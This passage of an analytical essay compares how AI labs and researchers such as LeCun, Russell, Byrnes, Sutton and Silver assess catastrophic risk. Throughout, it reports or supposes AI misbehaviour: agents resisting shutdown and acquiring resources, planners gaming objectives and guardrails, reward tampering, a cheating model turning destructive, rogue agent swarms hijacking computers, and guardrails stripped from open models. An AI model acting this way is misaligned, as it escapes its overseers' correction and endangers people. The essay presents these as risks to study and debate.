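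### The same technology with different fears

OpenAI accepts much of this reasoning but describes more gradual change. In a November 2025 post, it called the risks of superintelligent systems "potentially catastrophic" and said that nobody should deploy such systems without being able to align and control them robustly. It also raised the possibility that the whole field should slow down as AI approaches recursive self-improvement, when AI systems design their own successors. Particle.news' *OpenAI Warns of 'Potentially Catastrophic' Superintelligence Risk, Outlines Safety Push* reports that the company expects AI to make very small scientific discoveries in 2026 and more significant ones by 2028.

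An assumption that AI progress is continuous links OpenAI's research bet to its stance on risk. According to OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment*, the company once expected AGI to arrive in a single transformative moment, but now sees the first AGI as one point in a series of increasingly useful systems. On that view, a company can release each generation, see what goes wrong, and make the next one safer, which a sudden jump would not allow.

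Google DeepMind makes almost the same assumption. Shah and colleagues expect no large jumps for a given increase in computing power and research effort, but they do not assume progress will be gradual in calendar time. If AI does most of the research, several generations' worth of improvement could arrive in a few months. Each step would still be small, but people might have too little time to learn from one before the next.

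OpenAI's tone has also varied between documents, though its models over the same period belong to one technical lineage. Euronews (2026) reports that the company's April 2026 principles put less emphasis on AGI and more on spreading the technology widely than its 2018 charter did. heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026) describes the new text as more conciliatory and more political. By that November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, was proposing capability limits that labs would not cross until they could better understand and monitor their models.

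Meta's position is the furthest from Anthropic's. In July 2025, Meta's *Personal Superintelligence* acknowledged "novel safety concerns" and promised care over which models to release openly. But it presented the choice for the rest of the decade as whether AI would be a tool for personal empowerment or a force for replacing large parts of society. Meta's calmer view doesn't come from expecting less of the technology. Around the same time, the company reported that its systems had begun to improve themselves, slowly but undeniably, according to Tom's Guide's *Zuckerberg reveals Meta's AI superintelligence breakthrough*.

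In a public letter in August 2026, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, described "balance of power as the foundation of safety", as quoted in Fox Business' *Zuckerberg lays out vision to put superintelligent AI in everyone's hands*. According to The Week's *Meta*, the letter presents corporate control as the biggest risk, ahead of rogue agents or mass unemployment. Zuckerberg wants to give everybody a personal AI agent, offer American open models as an alternative to Chinese ones, and have government work with companies on safety testing.

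This position is coherent if AI systems reliably serve whoever holds them, because the danger then lies in who holds them, and distributing them widely prevents any one company or government from dominating. But if AI systems can acquire aims of their own, distributing them widely could make the problem worse, and Amodei's point about shared failures applies. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that one critic of Meta's position, Anthony Aguirre, who runs an AI safety non-profit, pointed to recent incidents in which AI models, including Meta's own, had hacked other companies.

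Meta's commercial interests could explain its view at least as well as any technical belief does. Meta makes its money from products that billions of people use, while Anthropic and OpenAI sell access to models that they keep private. If the danger is concentrated power, Meta's strategy looks like a public service. PPC Land, a marketing publication, noted that the letter never mentions advertising. The worry about concentrated power is convenient for Meta, but that doesn't make it unreasonable. Amodei shares it, and his list of dangers includes a dictator or a company using AI to seize power.

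Microsoft, which also builds LLMs, set up a "humanist superintelligence" team under Mustafa Suleyman and promised long-term attention to safety, according to Outlook Business' *OpenAI Warns of ‘Potentially Catastrophic’ Superintelligence Risks*.

### Why a worried lab would build at the frontier

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) gives the fullest current explanation of why Anthropic builds the systems it warns about. Amodei argues that several organisations can build powerful AI, so one company's abstention would not prevent it, and that how dangerous the technology is depends on how its makers train, test and restrain it. In his view, a careful company among the leaders can develop safety methods that others adopt and show that caution is compatible with commercial success. He calls this a "Race to the Top" and believes that it makes the total risk lower than it would be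 if Anthropic did not exist.

He gives an example from hiring. When a recruit chooses Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says those companies almost always become more interested in the practice after a few candidates do this. The mechanism is plausible, but the evidence is a chief executive's recollection, and it concerns practices that help with hiring. Other companies may be less likely to adopt a precaution that would delay them by six months.

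Another objection to the premise that somebody else would build it anyway is that every leading lab can say the same, and if they all act on it, they jointly create the race that each describes as unavoidable. Amodei's answer, in *The Adolescence of Technology*, is that if companies in democracies stopped, authoritarian countries would carry on, and that nobody has a meaningful way to enforce a promise to stop. He therefore favoured denying those countries advanced chips, which would give democracies a few years' lead and so more time to be cautious. This argument is about geopolitics and would be the same if the leading systems were world models.

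Amodei concedes that being ahead gives a company more influence over others but "also accelerates the field". Whether being ahead reduces risk overall depends on which effect is larger. Suppose the risk of catastrophe would be 10% without Anthropic. If the company's example makes everyone's systems a fifth safer, the risk falls to 8%. But if competition from Anthropic also leaves less time for safety research, and this raises the 8% by a third, the risk becomes 10.7%, slightly higher than without the company. Amodei says that Anthropic has at times given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission. That is relevant to the company's sincerity, but it doesn't show which effect is larger.

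Amodei's policy advice changed during 2026, though his view of the technology stayed much the same. In January he called stopping or even substantially slowing AI "fundamentally untenable", though he allowed for a slight moderation. In September, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote that companies must improve their models more slowly. One reason was that progress had accelerated sharply since the summer as AI took over more of AI research. The other was the Hugging Face incident, in which he saw a group of agents behaving like a fanatically devoted collective. He worried that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm could take over the entire internet with a network of hijacked computers.

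The September plan would first give outside evaluators employee-like access to each company, a step Anthropic promised to take unilaterally. Democratic countries would then coordinate limits on the pace of progress, and finally seek agreements with authoritarian governments. Amodei considers a slowdown useful now because researchers have something to study. He writes that slowing down in 2023 would have been like trying to learn about human psychology from experiments on bacteria. In November he also proposed legislation, including speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, but still described a pause or halt as infeasible and undesirable.

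Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but objects to letting the industry police itself. He points out that Anthropic was ahead at the time, and a slowdown that binds everyone would suit the leader. Outside evaluators and binding laws would partly answer this objection, provided that the companies do not choose the evaluators or draft the laws. Self-interest cannot fully explain the call for a slowdown, though, because OpenAI and SpaceX backed it while they were trying to catch up.

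### How much of this is scaling?

In November 2026, Pachocki published the trend in OpenAI's pre-training loss since GPT-3.5 and suggested that labs use loss, among other measurements, to set their limits. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, who led the 2020 study that made scaling laws famous, responded with Anthropic's own curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026).

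Kaplan writes that better algorithms have accounted for most of the growth in capabilities in recent years. Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, including some that advanced the frontier. The training run that Shah and colleagues discuss as technically feasible by 2030 would use 2 × 10<sup>29</sup>, at least 2,000 times as many. Kaplan still calls computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, because researchers need it to discover and test better algorithms.

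Model size and loss, which measures how poorly a model predicts text, no longer fully explain how capable a model is. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese summary of Kaplan's article, lists scores on a capability index alongside the losses. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a loss of about 0.876 and scored 137, while its reasoning model o3 had a worse loss of about 0.902 but scored 149. Much of the difference comes from reinforcement learning after pre-training, which the loss does not measure. Epoch AI, a research group, found that the growth rate of its own capability index nearly doubled in April 2024, roughly when reasoning models and reinforcement learning became more important.

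Outside estimates of algorithmic progress vary widely. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) contrasts a standard estimate, that the computation needed for a given level of ability falls about threefold a year, with its own estimate of 16 to 60 times. If computation in the largest runs grows fourfold a year, algorithms account for a little under half of the combined growth on a logarithmic scale under the standard estimate, and two-thirds to three-quarters under MIRI's. But MIRI's figures describe how quickly developers can reduce the computation needed to reproduce an existing level of ability, which may be easier than reaching a new one.

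Separating algorithms from computing power is also somewhat artificial. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* notes that the advantage of the transformer, the network design behind modern LLMs, over an older design grows with scale, so a test on a small computer would have underrated the improvement. In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) model algorithmic progress as a result of investment in computing. If they are right, a shortage of chips would slow algorithmic progress too.

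"Scaling lab" is therefore a fair label for a company that expects known methods, together with large amounts of computing for research, to lead to human-level AI, but it is misleading if it means a company that mainly makes the same model bigger. The distinction matters for risk because gains from new algorithms are harder to forecast than gains from size, and a limit on the computation in a single training run would not cover them.

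Kaplan also objects that a limit on loss would encourage labs to put more effort into reinforcement learning, which may be the more dangerous way to improve a model because it rewards success at tasks. Two labs with the same architecture could therefore face different risks because they train it differently, and outsiders know little about how their training differs.

### How far the stances differ

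The four companies do share some policy. In September 2026, six AI firms signed a voluntary White House accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight, according to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* lists Google, Meta, Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia at the meeting. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." A company could agree to that whether it feared extinction or expected a boom, so its signature reveals little about its view of the risk.

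Shared architecture could help explain why all four companies talk about timing in similar ways, since they watch the same kind of model improve, but so could shared commercial interests. Neither easily explains why Anthropic wants the whole industry to slow down while Meta wants everybody to have superintelligence. Part of the remaining variation comes from the kind of document, since a technical paper from 2025 and a chief executive's open letter from 2026 have different readers. But Amodei and Zuckerberg both wrote public essays as chief executives in the same year, and they disagree mainly about whether AI will reliably do what its owner wants.

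| | Anthropic | Google DeepMind | OpenAI | Meta |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical bet | Systems probably similar to today's LLMs | Learning and search with growing computation, including LLMs | A continuous series of more capable models | Personal superintelligence, with some open models |
| How soon | Powerful AI possibly within one to two years of January 2026 | AGI plausible by 2030 | Significant AI discoveries by 2028 | The rest of this decade decisive |
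| How likely is serious harm | A real risk, but neither inevitable nor probable from first principles | Likelier from misuse or misalignment than from honest mistakes | Possible enough to plan for | Corporate control a bigger risk than rogue agents |
| How severe | Up to human extinction | Up to permanent catastrophe for humanity | Potentially catastrophic | Concentrated power and the replacement of large parts of society |
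| How controllable | Good odds, given care and more time | Two lines of defence, with many open problems | More technical work necessary before anyone deploys superintelligence | Balance of power, plus safety testing |
| Policy | Slower progress, outside evaluators and legislation, but no halt | Common standards across the industry | Common standards and possibly a slowdown across the field | Wide access and testing in collaboration with government |
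| Assumption joining bet and stance | Training produces behaviour that developers do not specify | The current paradigm continues without sudden jumps | Each generation teaches developers how to make the next one safe | AI serves whoever holds it |

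## What world-model and reinforcement-learning researchers say about risk

In a conversation titled *Learning Abstractions*, Yann LeCun told James Manyika, a senior Google executive, that there is "no question" in his mind that machines will one day be as intelligent as humans in all domains (LeCun and Manyika, 2026). In 2025 he thought human-level AI could arrive within five to ten years, according to Digital Watch. His lack of concern about extinction therefore can't come from a belief that such machines are impossible or far off.

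LeCun's position rests on two claims. The first is that LLMs are hard to control but will never be capable enough to threaten humanity. The second is that the systems that will be capable enough will have a different design, which engineers can make safe. Either claim could be true without the other, and the second matters more for extinction risk because it concerns the machines LeCun expects to be powerful.

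### Why LeCun expects language models to fall short

One of his arguments compares a chatbot with a small child. In Gamble's interview *AI for the Real World*, which discloses that LeCun's company is in the portfolio of the investor Zetta, he estimates that a four-year-old has been awake for 16,000 hours. Each eye has about a million nerve fibres, and each fibre carries about one byte a second. That gives

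2 × 10<sup>6</sup> bytes per second × 16,000 hours × 3,600 seconds per hour ≈ 1.2 × 10<sup>14</sup> bytes

which is roughly the size of the text used to pre-train a modern LLM. A person would need some 400,000 years to read that text. LeCun concludes that training on text alone will never produce human-level AI.

The arithmetic is correct, but a byte count doesn't measure content. Two glimpses of a kitchen in a row are almost identical, whereas a page of a physics textbook condenses centuries of experiments. People blind from birth also grow up with ordinary human intelligence. The comparison shows that children have a rich source of knowledge that text leaves out, but not that a system can't make up the difference from other sources. Developers already train LLMs on images as well as text.

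LeCun's argument about planning is stronger. He holds that an intelligent system solves a new problem by searching, which means proposing possible answers, checking them and keeping the best, as a chess program does with moves. A pure LLM produces one token (a word or part of a word) after another, with no such search. LeCun concedes to Manyika that some systems generate many candidate answers and use a second network to choose among them, but he calls this a primitive form of search and says that these systems are no longer pure LLMs. That narrows his claim considerably, because the products that worry Hinton and Amodei are not pure LLMs either.

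LeCun has also used a calculation about errors in his talks. If each token has a probability *e* of taking an answer off course, and errors are independent and can't be repaired, an answer of *n* tokens stays on course with probability (1 − *e*)<sup>*n*</sup>. With an error rate of one in a thousand, a 1,000-token answer stays on course 37% of the time, and a 10,000-token answer about once in 22,000 attempts. But a reasoning model can notice a mistake and go back, so its errors are neither independent nor permanent. Some of LeCun's earlier claims about what text-trained models could never do have already proved wrong.

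LeCun makes an exception for mathematics and programming, where he told Gamble that the reasoning consists of manipulating symbols. This exception matters a great deal for risk, because AI research is mostly mathematics and programming, and so is breaking into computers. An LLM that never learned to clear a dinner table could still attack a power company's network or speed up the development of its successors, including ones with a different architecture. LeCun could therefore be right about common sense without addressing much of what worries Amodei.

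### Why he calls them unsafe

LeCun's objection to the safety of LLMs is separate from his objection to their intelligence. Developers make an LLM behave by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on examples of good answers. In the conversation with Manyika, LeCun argues that because the number of possible questions is infinite, a "long tail" of prompts will remain outside the training set however many examples developers add. On those prompts, a system that seemed brilliant may suddenly produce nonsense or something worse.

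A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10<sup>94</sup> possible prompts of 20 tokens, although nearly all are gibberish. A billion training examples would cover one in 10<sup>85</sup> of them. But children learn to add after practising only a tiny fraction of all possible sums, because they learn a rule and apply it to new numbers. Counting prompts therefore can't settle the more important question of how well good behaviour carries over from the training examples to everything else. In an Anthropic experiment, a model that had learned to cheat became destructive in other ways, which suggests that behaviour does carry over, though not always as developers hope.

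LeCun went further in a February 2026 post, reproduced in *AI Development As Acceleration Stresses Institutional Wisdom* (2026). He agreed with Bengio that LLMs are "intrinsically unsafe" but for a different reason, arguing that they have no objectives and merely emulate the people who wrote their training text. While Bengio wants to take goals out of AI, LeCun recommended "the exact opposite", which is to give a system goals and build it so that it can do nothing but fulfil them within its guardrails.

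He sounded less troubled by LLMs in Seoul that October. According to the Korean news report *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박* (박, 2026), he said that developers can fine-tune LLMs not to give dangerous answers, and that current AI is not clever enough to control humanity. His February and October statements are consistent only if an LLM's lack of intelligence limits the damage when fine-tuning fails. If fine-tuning works well, LLMs are safer than he said in February, and his own design has less of an advantage.

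### How an objective-driven planner works

LeCun calls his alternative objective-driven AI. On the title slide of his Harvard lecture, *Objective-Driven AI* (LeCun, 2024), he promises systems that learn, reason and plan "yet are steerable and safe". A simplified example of a household robot shows how the safety is supposed to work. Anna, on the sofa, asks the robot for a cup of tea while a toddler plays on the floor between her and the kitchen.

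1. **Perceive.** The robot's cameras feed a network that summarises the room: where the cup, Anna, the toddler and the furniture are. The summary leaves out the pattern on the carpet.
2. **Predict.** The robot imagines several sequences of movements. For each one, its world model predicts how the summary will change, step by step.
3. **Score.** A cost function gives each predicted future a number, with lower numbers for better outcomes. Here the cost is the seconds Anna waits for her tea.
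4. **Reject.** The robot discards any plan that breaks a guardrail. One guardrail forbids carrying hot liquid within a metre of a child.
5. **Act.** The robot carries out the first movement of the best remaining plan, looks again, and plans afresh in case the toddler has moved.

| Plan | Anna's wait | Closest the tea comes to the toddler | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walk straight across | 20 seconds | 0.4 metres | Rejected |
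| Go round behind the table | 35 seconds | 1.8 metres | Chosen |
| Wait until the toddler leaves | 90 seconds | 3 metres | Allowed, but slower |

The robot chooses actions *a*<sub>1</sub> to *a*<sub>T</sub> that minimise the total cost C(*s*<sub>1</sub>) + … + C(*s*<sub>T</sub>). The world model *f* predicts each state as *s*<sub>t</sub> = *f*(*s*<sub>t−1</sub>, *a*<sub>t</sub>), and every predicted state must pass the guardrail test.

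This approach is attractive because the robot doesn't have to be trained on the particular room it is in. A fine-tuned LLM depends on the present situation resembling its training examples, while the planner applies its rule to each plan it considers. In Paris in February 2025, LeCun described such systems as safe "by design, not by fine-tuning", according to the transcript at Language Log.

Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* (2022) describes the design more fully. It divides the cost function into a fixed "intrinsic cost", which measures immediate discomfort such as damage to the robot or a broken rule, and a "critic", a network that learns to predict future discomfort. In that version, breaking a rule only adds to the total cost, which is weaker than an outright ban. If the guardrail in Anna's house added a penalty of 10, walking straight past the toddler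 would cost 20 + 10 = 30, and the robot would choose it over the safe route at 35. In his 2026 post, LeCun says that the system must obey its guardrails, which requires an outright ban.

### AMI Labs and its safety claim

LeCun was Meta's chief AI scientist for 12 years, according to Dina's *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (2026), before he founded AMI Labs to build this kind of system. The company raised $1.03 billion in March 2026, then the largest seed round in Europe, according to BestHub's *Yann LeCun's New AMI Labs Secures $1.03B to Build a World‑Model Alternative*. His co-founder Alexandre LeBrun said that the company would have no product or revenue in the short term. It therefore depends on promises for now, which is consistent with the sociology of expectations.

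In *Real World. Real Intelligence*, published on its website, AMI Labs promises systems with four properties, one of which is being "controllable and safe", and says they will plan "subject to safety guardrails". Its target markets include industrial process control, robotics and healthcare. LeBrun argues that the false statements LLMs produce are especially dangerous in fields such as medicine.

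For some of these markets the claim is plausible. The engineers of a chemical plant know which temperatures and pressures are dangerous, have sensors that measure them, and can write limits that a planner must respect. Industry has used controllers of this general type for decades. But safety here means reliability within a known set of hazards, which is poor evidence about the kind of machine discussed in arguments about extinction, one that outthinks its operators and can act anywhere. Meta's experiment with robot arms tested whether a learned world model could plan at all, and the arms had little opportunity to cause serious harm.

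### What the objective leaves out

For decades, people concerned about extinction from AI have worried about a capable planner with a fixed objective, which is what LeCun's design is. LLMs departed in some ways from this classical argument, since predicting text is not obviously a goal in the world. LeCun proposes to build systems that do have such a goal.

Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist who co-wrote the standard AI textbook, has made the best-known version of this argument. An objective usually covers only some of the things people care about. If sacrificing something it leaves out improves the score even slightly, a good optimiser will sacrifice it, perhaps completely. Anna's robot has an option missing from the table. It could lift the toddler into the hall, shut the door and walk straight across, all in 30 seconds. The tea would never come within a metre of the child, so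 this plan passes the guardrail and is five seconds faster than the safe route.

The designers can add a rule against handling children, but the robot might then roll a ball into the hall for the toddler to follow. Each rule removes one bad plan, and a more capable planner finds more of the plans that nobody thought to forbid. This is compatible with LeCun's statement that a system can do nothing but fulfil its goal, because the robot did fulfil its goal.

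Another difficulty is that applying a guardrail depends on learned networks. The rule can specify one metre exactly, but the robot relies on its perception network to recognise a child, and the network may miss one under a blanket. The world model also has to predict where the toddler will go, which is hard. JEPA's strength is that it drops unpredictable details, but some of those details could matter for safety. The 2022 design can represent several possible futures, but somebody then has to decide how unlikely an accident must be before the robot may proceed. At a threshold of one in 1,000, a robot that carries 20 hot drinks a day and takes the maximum allowed risk each time would break the rule about seven times a year.

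Searching for good plans makes the model's errors more harmful. Suppose the robot compares a million plans and the model wrongly scores only one in 100,000 as quick and harmless. The planner is likely to choose one of those ten bad plans because it selects plans that score well. Ordinary testing could easily miss such errors, since a random sample of 1,000 plans would include one of the ten only about 1% of the time.

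Steven Byrnes, a safety researcher who works on brain-like AI, applied this reasoning to LeCun's 2022 position paper in *LeCun's "A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence" has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2023). He starts with the drives that LeCun suggests for the intrinsic cost, including hunger, pain and curiosity. A robot that dislikes a low battery has a reason to make sure that nobody can stop it recharging. Byrnes cites Russell's quip that "you can't fetch the coffee when you're dead" to illustrate instrumental convergence, the tendency of almost any goal to give a capable system a reason to stay switched on, acquire resources and prevent changes to its goal. Hinton similarly told Ma that an AI may derive subgoals that lead it to want to get rid of people.

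Byrnes thinks deleting hunger and pain from the list would not be enough, because a useful goal such as designing a better solar cell creates the same incentives. Curiosity may be hard to delete at all. LeCun told Manyika that when a system can't predict the outcome of an action, it should take the action and learn from the result, as infants do when they throw toys off a high chair. That is hard to reconcile with guardrails, which work only when the system can predict what its actions will do. A designer could let the system explore only in a simulator or a padded room, but would have to define the room's limits.

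The paper also proposes kinder drives, such as pleasure at human joy and praise, but describes them in only a few phrases, so Byrnes had to guess how they would work. He imagines people labelling video frames for signs of joy, praise and pain, a network learning to reproduce the labels, and the designers freezing that network inside the cost function. The network might then give a nearly perfect score to a room full of people strapped to beds on heroin drips, deliriously thanking the machine. It could misjudge situations unlike its training examples, and so could the critic when it estimates how a novel plan will turn out. Meta acknowledges in its own account that how to train the critic was still undecided.

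One reader objected that the cost function would receive the world model's abstract summaries, not raw video. Byrnes replied that this might ease one problem but create another. The cost function is supposed to stay fixed while the world model keeps learning, so the meaning of the summaries may change. The guardrail in Anna's house might keep checking a number that used to encode the distance to the nearest child but now encodes the distance to the nearest person sitting down.

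Russell's remedy is to make the machine uncertain about what people want. Suppose a robot assigns a 90% chance that a plan is worth 10 to Anna and a 10% chance that it is worth −50. Acting without asking is worth 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4 on average. If Anna can stop a bad plan, the average rises to 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 0 = 9, so the robot does better by leaving her in charge of the off switch. A robot that treats its cost function as certainly correct gains nothing from her veto. In his paper, LeCun makes the intrinsic cost immutable to prevent it from drifting towards bad behaviour, which is sensible if the designers got the cost right but dangerous otherwise. A weakness of Russell's approach is that it assumes Anna can recognise a bad plan.

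None of this shows that an objective-driven system would be worse than an LLM agent. Byrnes notes that LeCun's kind of design has a real advantage, because the world model and the critic are separate parts and engineers know where each one is and what it is for. To find out why the robot shut the toddler in the hall, someone could look up the predicted outcome and its score. Another commenter on Byrnes's post suggested adding networks that translate the world model's states into ordinary language, and having the world model learn slowly enough for people to keep up with it. *H-JEPA might be technically alignable in a modified form* develops similar proposals. Byrnes's critique is good evidence that nobody has yet shown LeCun's design to be safe by construction, but it doesn't show how often such a system would go badly wrong. It relies on thought experiments because there is no capable system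 of this kind to test.

### LeCun's replies

LeCun's main answer is that engineers will solve these problems as they go. In social media posts he has compared worrying about superhuman AI today with worrying about the safety of turbojets in 1920. Cars and aircraft became reliable through repeated refinement, and he expects AI to do the same. He accepts that mistakes may hurt some people, as they did in aviation, but doesn't accept that they could wipe out humanity. In Seoul he told reporters that with proper safety standards AI development is safer than building jets. He also said that AI improves gradually in many fields, so a superhuman machine can't suddenly appear and take over.

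The comparison has some merit. Nobody could have written useful safety rules for jet airliners before there were jet engines, and people who raise early alarms about a technology often worry about the wrong parts. But aviation became safer because crashes were limited in scale and investigators could examine the wreckage. A planner with a flawed objective, unlike a flawed aircraft, may also have a reason to prevent people from finding the flaw. Learning from failures works when people survive and notice them, so the argument assumes part of what it sets out to show, that AI failures will be of this kind. The comparison also seems to favour strict certification and independent inspectors, which is how aviation became safe and is closer to Hinton's policy than LeCun's tone suggests.

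LeCun also writes in his posts that debating the safety of human-level AI before somebody has a semi-credible design for it is like "discussing the sex of angels". That position was reasonable when he was an academic with a sketch of a design, but it is harder to maintain now that he has a company, a billion dollars and a design he considers credible. Byrnes compares the situation to planning to breed a new intelligent species and devoting only a few sentences to whether it will care about people. He argues that most engineering details can wait, but that this question should come first.

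LeCun has also argued, since before 2022, that people confuse intelligence with the desire to dominate. He says evolution gave humans that desire, and a machine will lack it unless somebody builds it in. This is a good answer to anyone who expects AI to be ambitious because clever people sometimes are, but it doesn't answer Russell. His example is a coffee-fetching robot that has no ambition and resists being switched off only because it can't fetch coffee when it's off. LeCun's best response is probably that a guardrail could forbid such resistance. His planner forms explicit subgoals as it breaks a task into parts, and engineers could inspect them. The guardrail would still need a definition of resistance that covers hiding the switch, distracting the person trying to reach it, or finishing the job before she gets there.

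He also expects people to stay in charge. He told Manyika that AI systems will be like a staff of research assistants, and that even if they are better than us at research, "we will still be their boss". Professors who supervise students cleverer than themselves rely on those students wanting a degree, fearing dismissal and sharing most of their ideas of right and wrong. AI systems would need some substitute for all of these.

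LeCun was more combative in his October 2026 interview with Forlini. The headline applied his phrase "zero concerns" to human extinction, but in the article it refers to that year's incidents with rogue AI agents. He called Amodei "deluded" and said that many people in AI safety have an agenda, meaning effective altruism, a philosophical movement with a strong interest in AI risk. These insults add nothing to the argument about planners and guardrails. He also described Anthropic's and OpenAI's warnings as "the worst marketing campaign you can possibly imagine", which is relevant to the theory that labs use alarm as advertising because he competes with both companies and has no reason to flatter them.

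In Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Yann Lecun*, from 2024, LeCun calls the concentration of power through proprietary AI a much bigger danger than everything else. French Tech Journal's *LLM-pilled* reports that at a Paris technology fair in 2026 he accused companies like Anthropic of lobbying to make open-source AI illegal, and compared people who would restrict AI with those who resisted the printing press. He argued that AI assistants will filter most of what people read, so democracy needs many of them, built on open models.

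AMI Labs says it will publish its research and contribute to open source, which creates a problem for LeCun's safety claim that he seems not to have addressed. If the guardrails are a separate, clearly labelled part of an open system, anyone who downloads it can delete them, or replace "bring the tea" with a harmful objective. Because the system must obey its objective, its safety depends on who writes that objective. LeCun may think that many good systems will hold the few bad ones in check, but that is a claim about society and would need its own evidence.

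### Similar bets with different fears

If scepticism about LLMs and faith in learned simulation led naturally to LeCun's calm about risk, other researchers with similar bets should share it. Fei-Fei Li comes closest, though her position is more moderate. She created ImageNet, the labelled photograph collection that helped to start the deep learning boom, and now runs World Labs. Its first product, Marble, turns text, pictures or video into three-dimensional environments that designers can edit. Unlike JEPA, her world models generate a scene in detail. She told the Guardian in 2023 that she was more concerned about the risks that are here and now, and she has asked for policy based on science, not science fiction.

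Yet Li also co-led a working group on frontier AI for California's governor. Its 2025 report recommended that developers disclose their safety practices, that outsiders be able to assess models, and that the law protect whistleblowers. It also advised policymakers to prepare for harms nobody has yet observed, since people can predict what a nuclear weapon will do without setting one off. LeCun would probably not make that comparison. Li has not publicly connected her views on regulation to her research on three-dimensional scenes.

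Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, agrees with part of LeCun's technical assessment of current AI. At the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026, he said that current AI was "nowhere near" human-level AGI, while LeCun said that LLMs would never get there and Amodei predicted that AI would soon replace software developers (Fortune, 2026). Hassabis has long been enthusiastic about world models. Google DeepMind presented Genie 3, which generates worlds that a user can move around in, as a step towards AGI because agents can practise inside them. LeCun wants a world model to be the part of an agent that predicts consequences, while Genie is used to train agents that may work quite differently.

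Hassabis takes the possibility of an AI catastrophe seriously. He signed the 2023 statement that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war, and his company's safety plan is based on the premise that AI could cause severe harm. Because he also runs one of the largest LLM programmes, his case can't isolate how a belief in world models affects a person's view of risk. But it does show that someone can consider world models important, think AGI needs more than current systems, and still be worried.

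Richard Sutton, who shared the 2024 Turing Award for his work on reinforcement learning, is as dismissive of LLMs as LeCun is. He considers them a dead end because they imitate people and have no goals of their own in the world. But while LeCun expects humans to stay in charge of AI, Sutton thinks AI will inevitably succeed humanity as the leading form of intelligence. He argues that no single authority speaks for all of humanity, that researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works, that they will not stop at the human level, and that the most intelligent beings will gain resources and power over time.

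Sutton isn't alarmed by this. He has said that people should prepare for succession rather than resist it, and that they can choose to regard the machines as their offspring. So he gives a high probability to something that many others would count as an existential catastrophe, but he declines to call it one. He would rank near LeCun in a survey of how worried researchers are, but above Hinton in a survey of how likely they think humans are to lose control. Sutton and LeCun differ because of a political forecast and a moral judgement about what deserves to survive, not because of their opinion of LLMs, which is low in both cases.

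The last step in Sutton's argument, from intelligence to power, is the weakest. Intelligence helps in acquiring power, but the most intelligent people seldom run countries, and an AI system at first has only the resources its owners grant it. Whether it can later gain resources without their permission depends on whether people keep control of it, which is the question the argument was meant to settle.

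David Silver led the Google DeepMind team that built AlphaGo and AlphaZero, which mastered Go. AlphaZero learned entirely by playing against itself. He and Sutton wrote *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), which predicts that agents will learn mainly from long streams of their own experience, with rewards taken from the world. For example, an agent asked to improve a person's fitness might learn from their heart rate, sleep and step counts. Silver has since left DeepMind to found Ineffable Intelligence, a London company that is trying to build superintelligence this way.

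The paper's passage on safety is short but more candid than AMI Labs' website. Silver and Sutton acknowledge that agents acting on their own for long periods give people fewer opportunities to intervene, and that systems that move away from human data may be harder to interpret. They also expect three benefits. An agent that keeps learning can adapt when its surroundings change or when people become unhappy with it. Its reward can also change, so an agent told to make paperclips would be corrected long before it used up the planet's resources. Real-world experiments also take time, which slows self-improvement.

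The time that drug trials take limits how fast even a very intelligent agent can develop drugs. Time is much less of a limit in programming and mathematics, where an agent can run thousands of experiments overnight. Silver and Sutton's proposal to correct the reward through feedback is more attractive than LeCun's immutable cost because the designers don't have to be right the first time, but it also gives the agent a reason to influence the feedback. A household robot that is rewarded when its owner seems content could learn to make better tea or to hide a broken cup. Byrnes evidently considered the two proposals similar, because his reply to Silver and Sutton has the same title as his critique of LeCun, except for the name of the paper.

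Without LeCun, then, the label "world models" predicts a low opinion of learning from text but very little about a researcher's views on risk. Five prominent people are not a representative sample, and a survey might find a tendency that these cases hide. But there is also reason to expect little connection, because a world model can serve a planner, a training simulator, a film designer or Bengio's predictor, and the danger depends on what is built on it. LeCun, Silver and Sutton disagree about that part of the system. LeCun would fix the objective in advance, while Silver and Sutton would let experience revise it, and Sutton doesn't expect humans to stay in control either way.

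Mark Zuckerberg, who is outside this group, shares LeCun's fear of concentrated power more closely than the other researchers in it do. He also recommends the same remedy, open software, although Meta is betting on the LLMs that LeCun calls a dead end. The two men worked together for more than a decade, and LeCun told the Paris audience that he had argued vehemently inside Meta for releasing Llama 2 openly. A shared employer and a shared belief in open software fit the evidence on this point better than architecture does.

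## What advocates of neurosymbolic and safety-first designs say about risk

LLM sceptics hold at least three views of AI risk. LeCun sees little danger, and François Chollet's view is close to his. Gary Marcus worries mainly that people will trust weak systems too much. Stuart Russell expects LLMs to fall short and fears whatever design comes next. Yoshua Bengio chose his research bet because he already feared the risks of AI.

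### Marcus and the trouble with trusting weak systems

Gary Marcus is a cognitive scientist and professor emeritus at New York University who has founded two AI companies, one of which Uber bought. He thinks that building AGI will mean dropping LLMs and starting again, perhaps with neurosymbolic AI, according to the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *Could an Alternative AI Save Us From a Bubble?*

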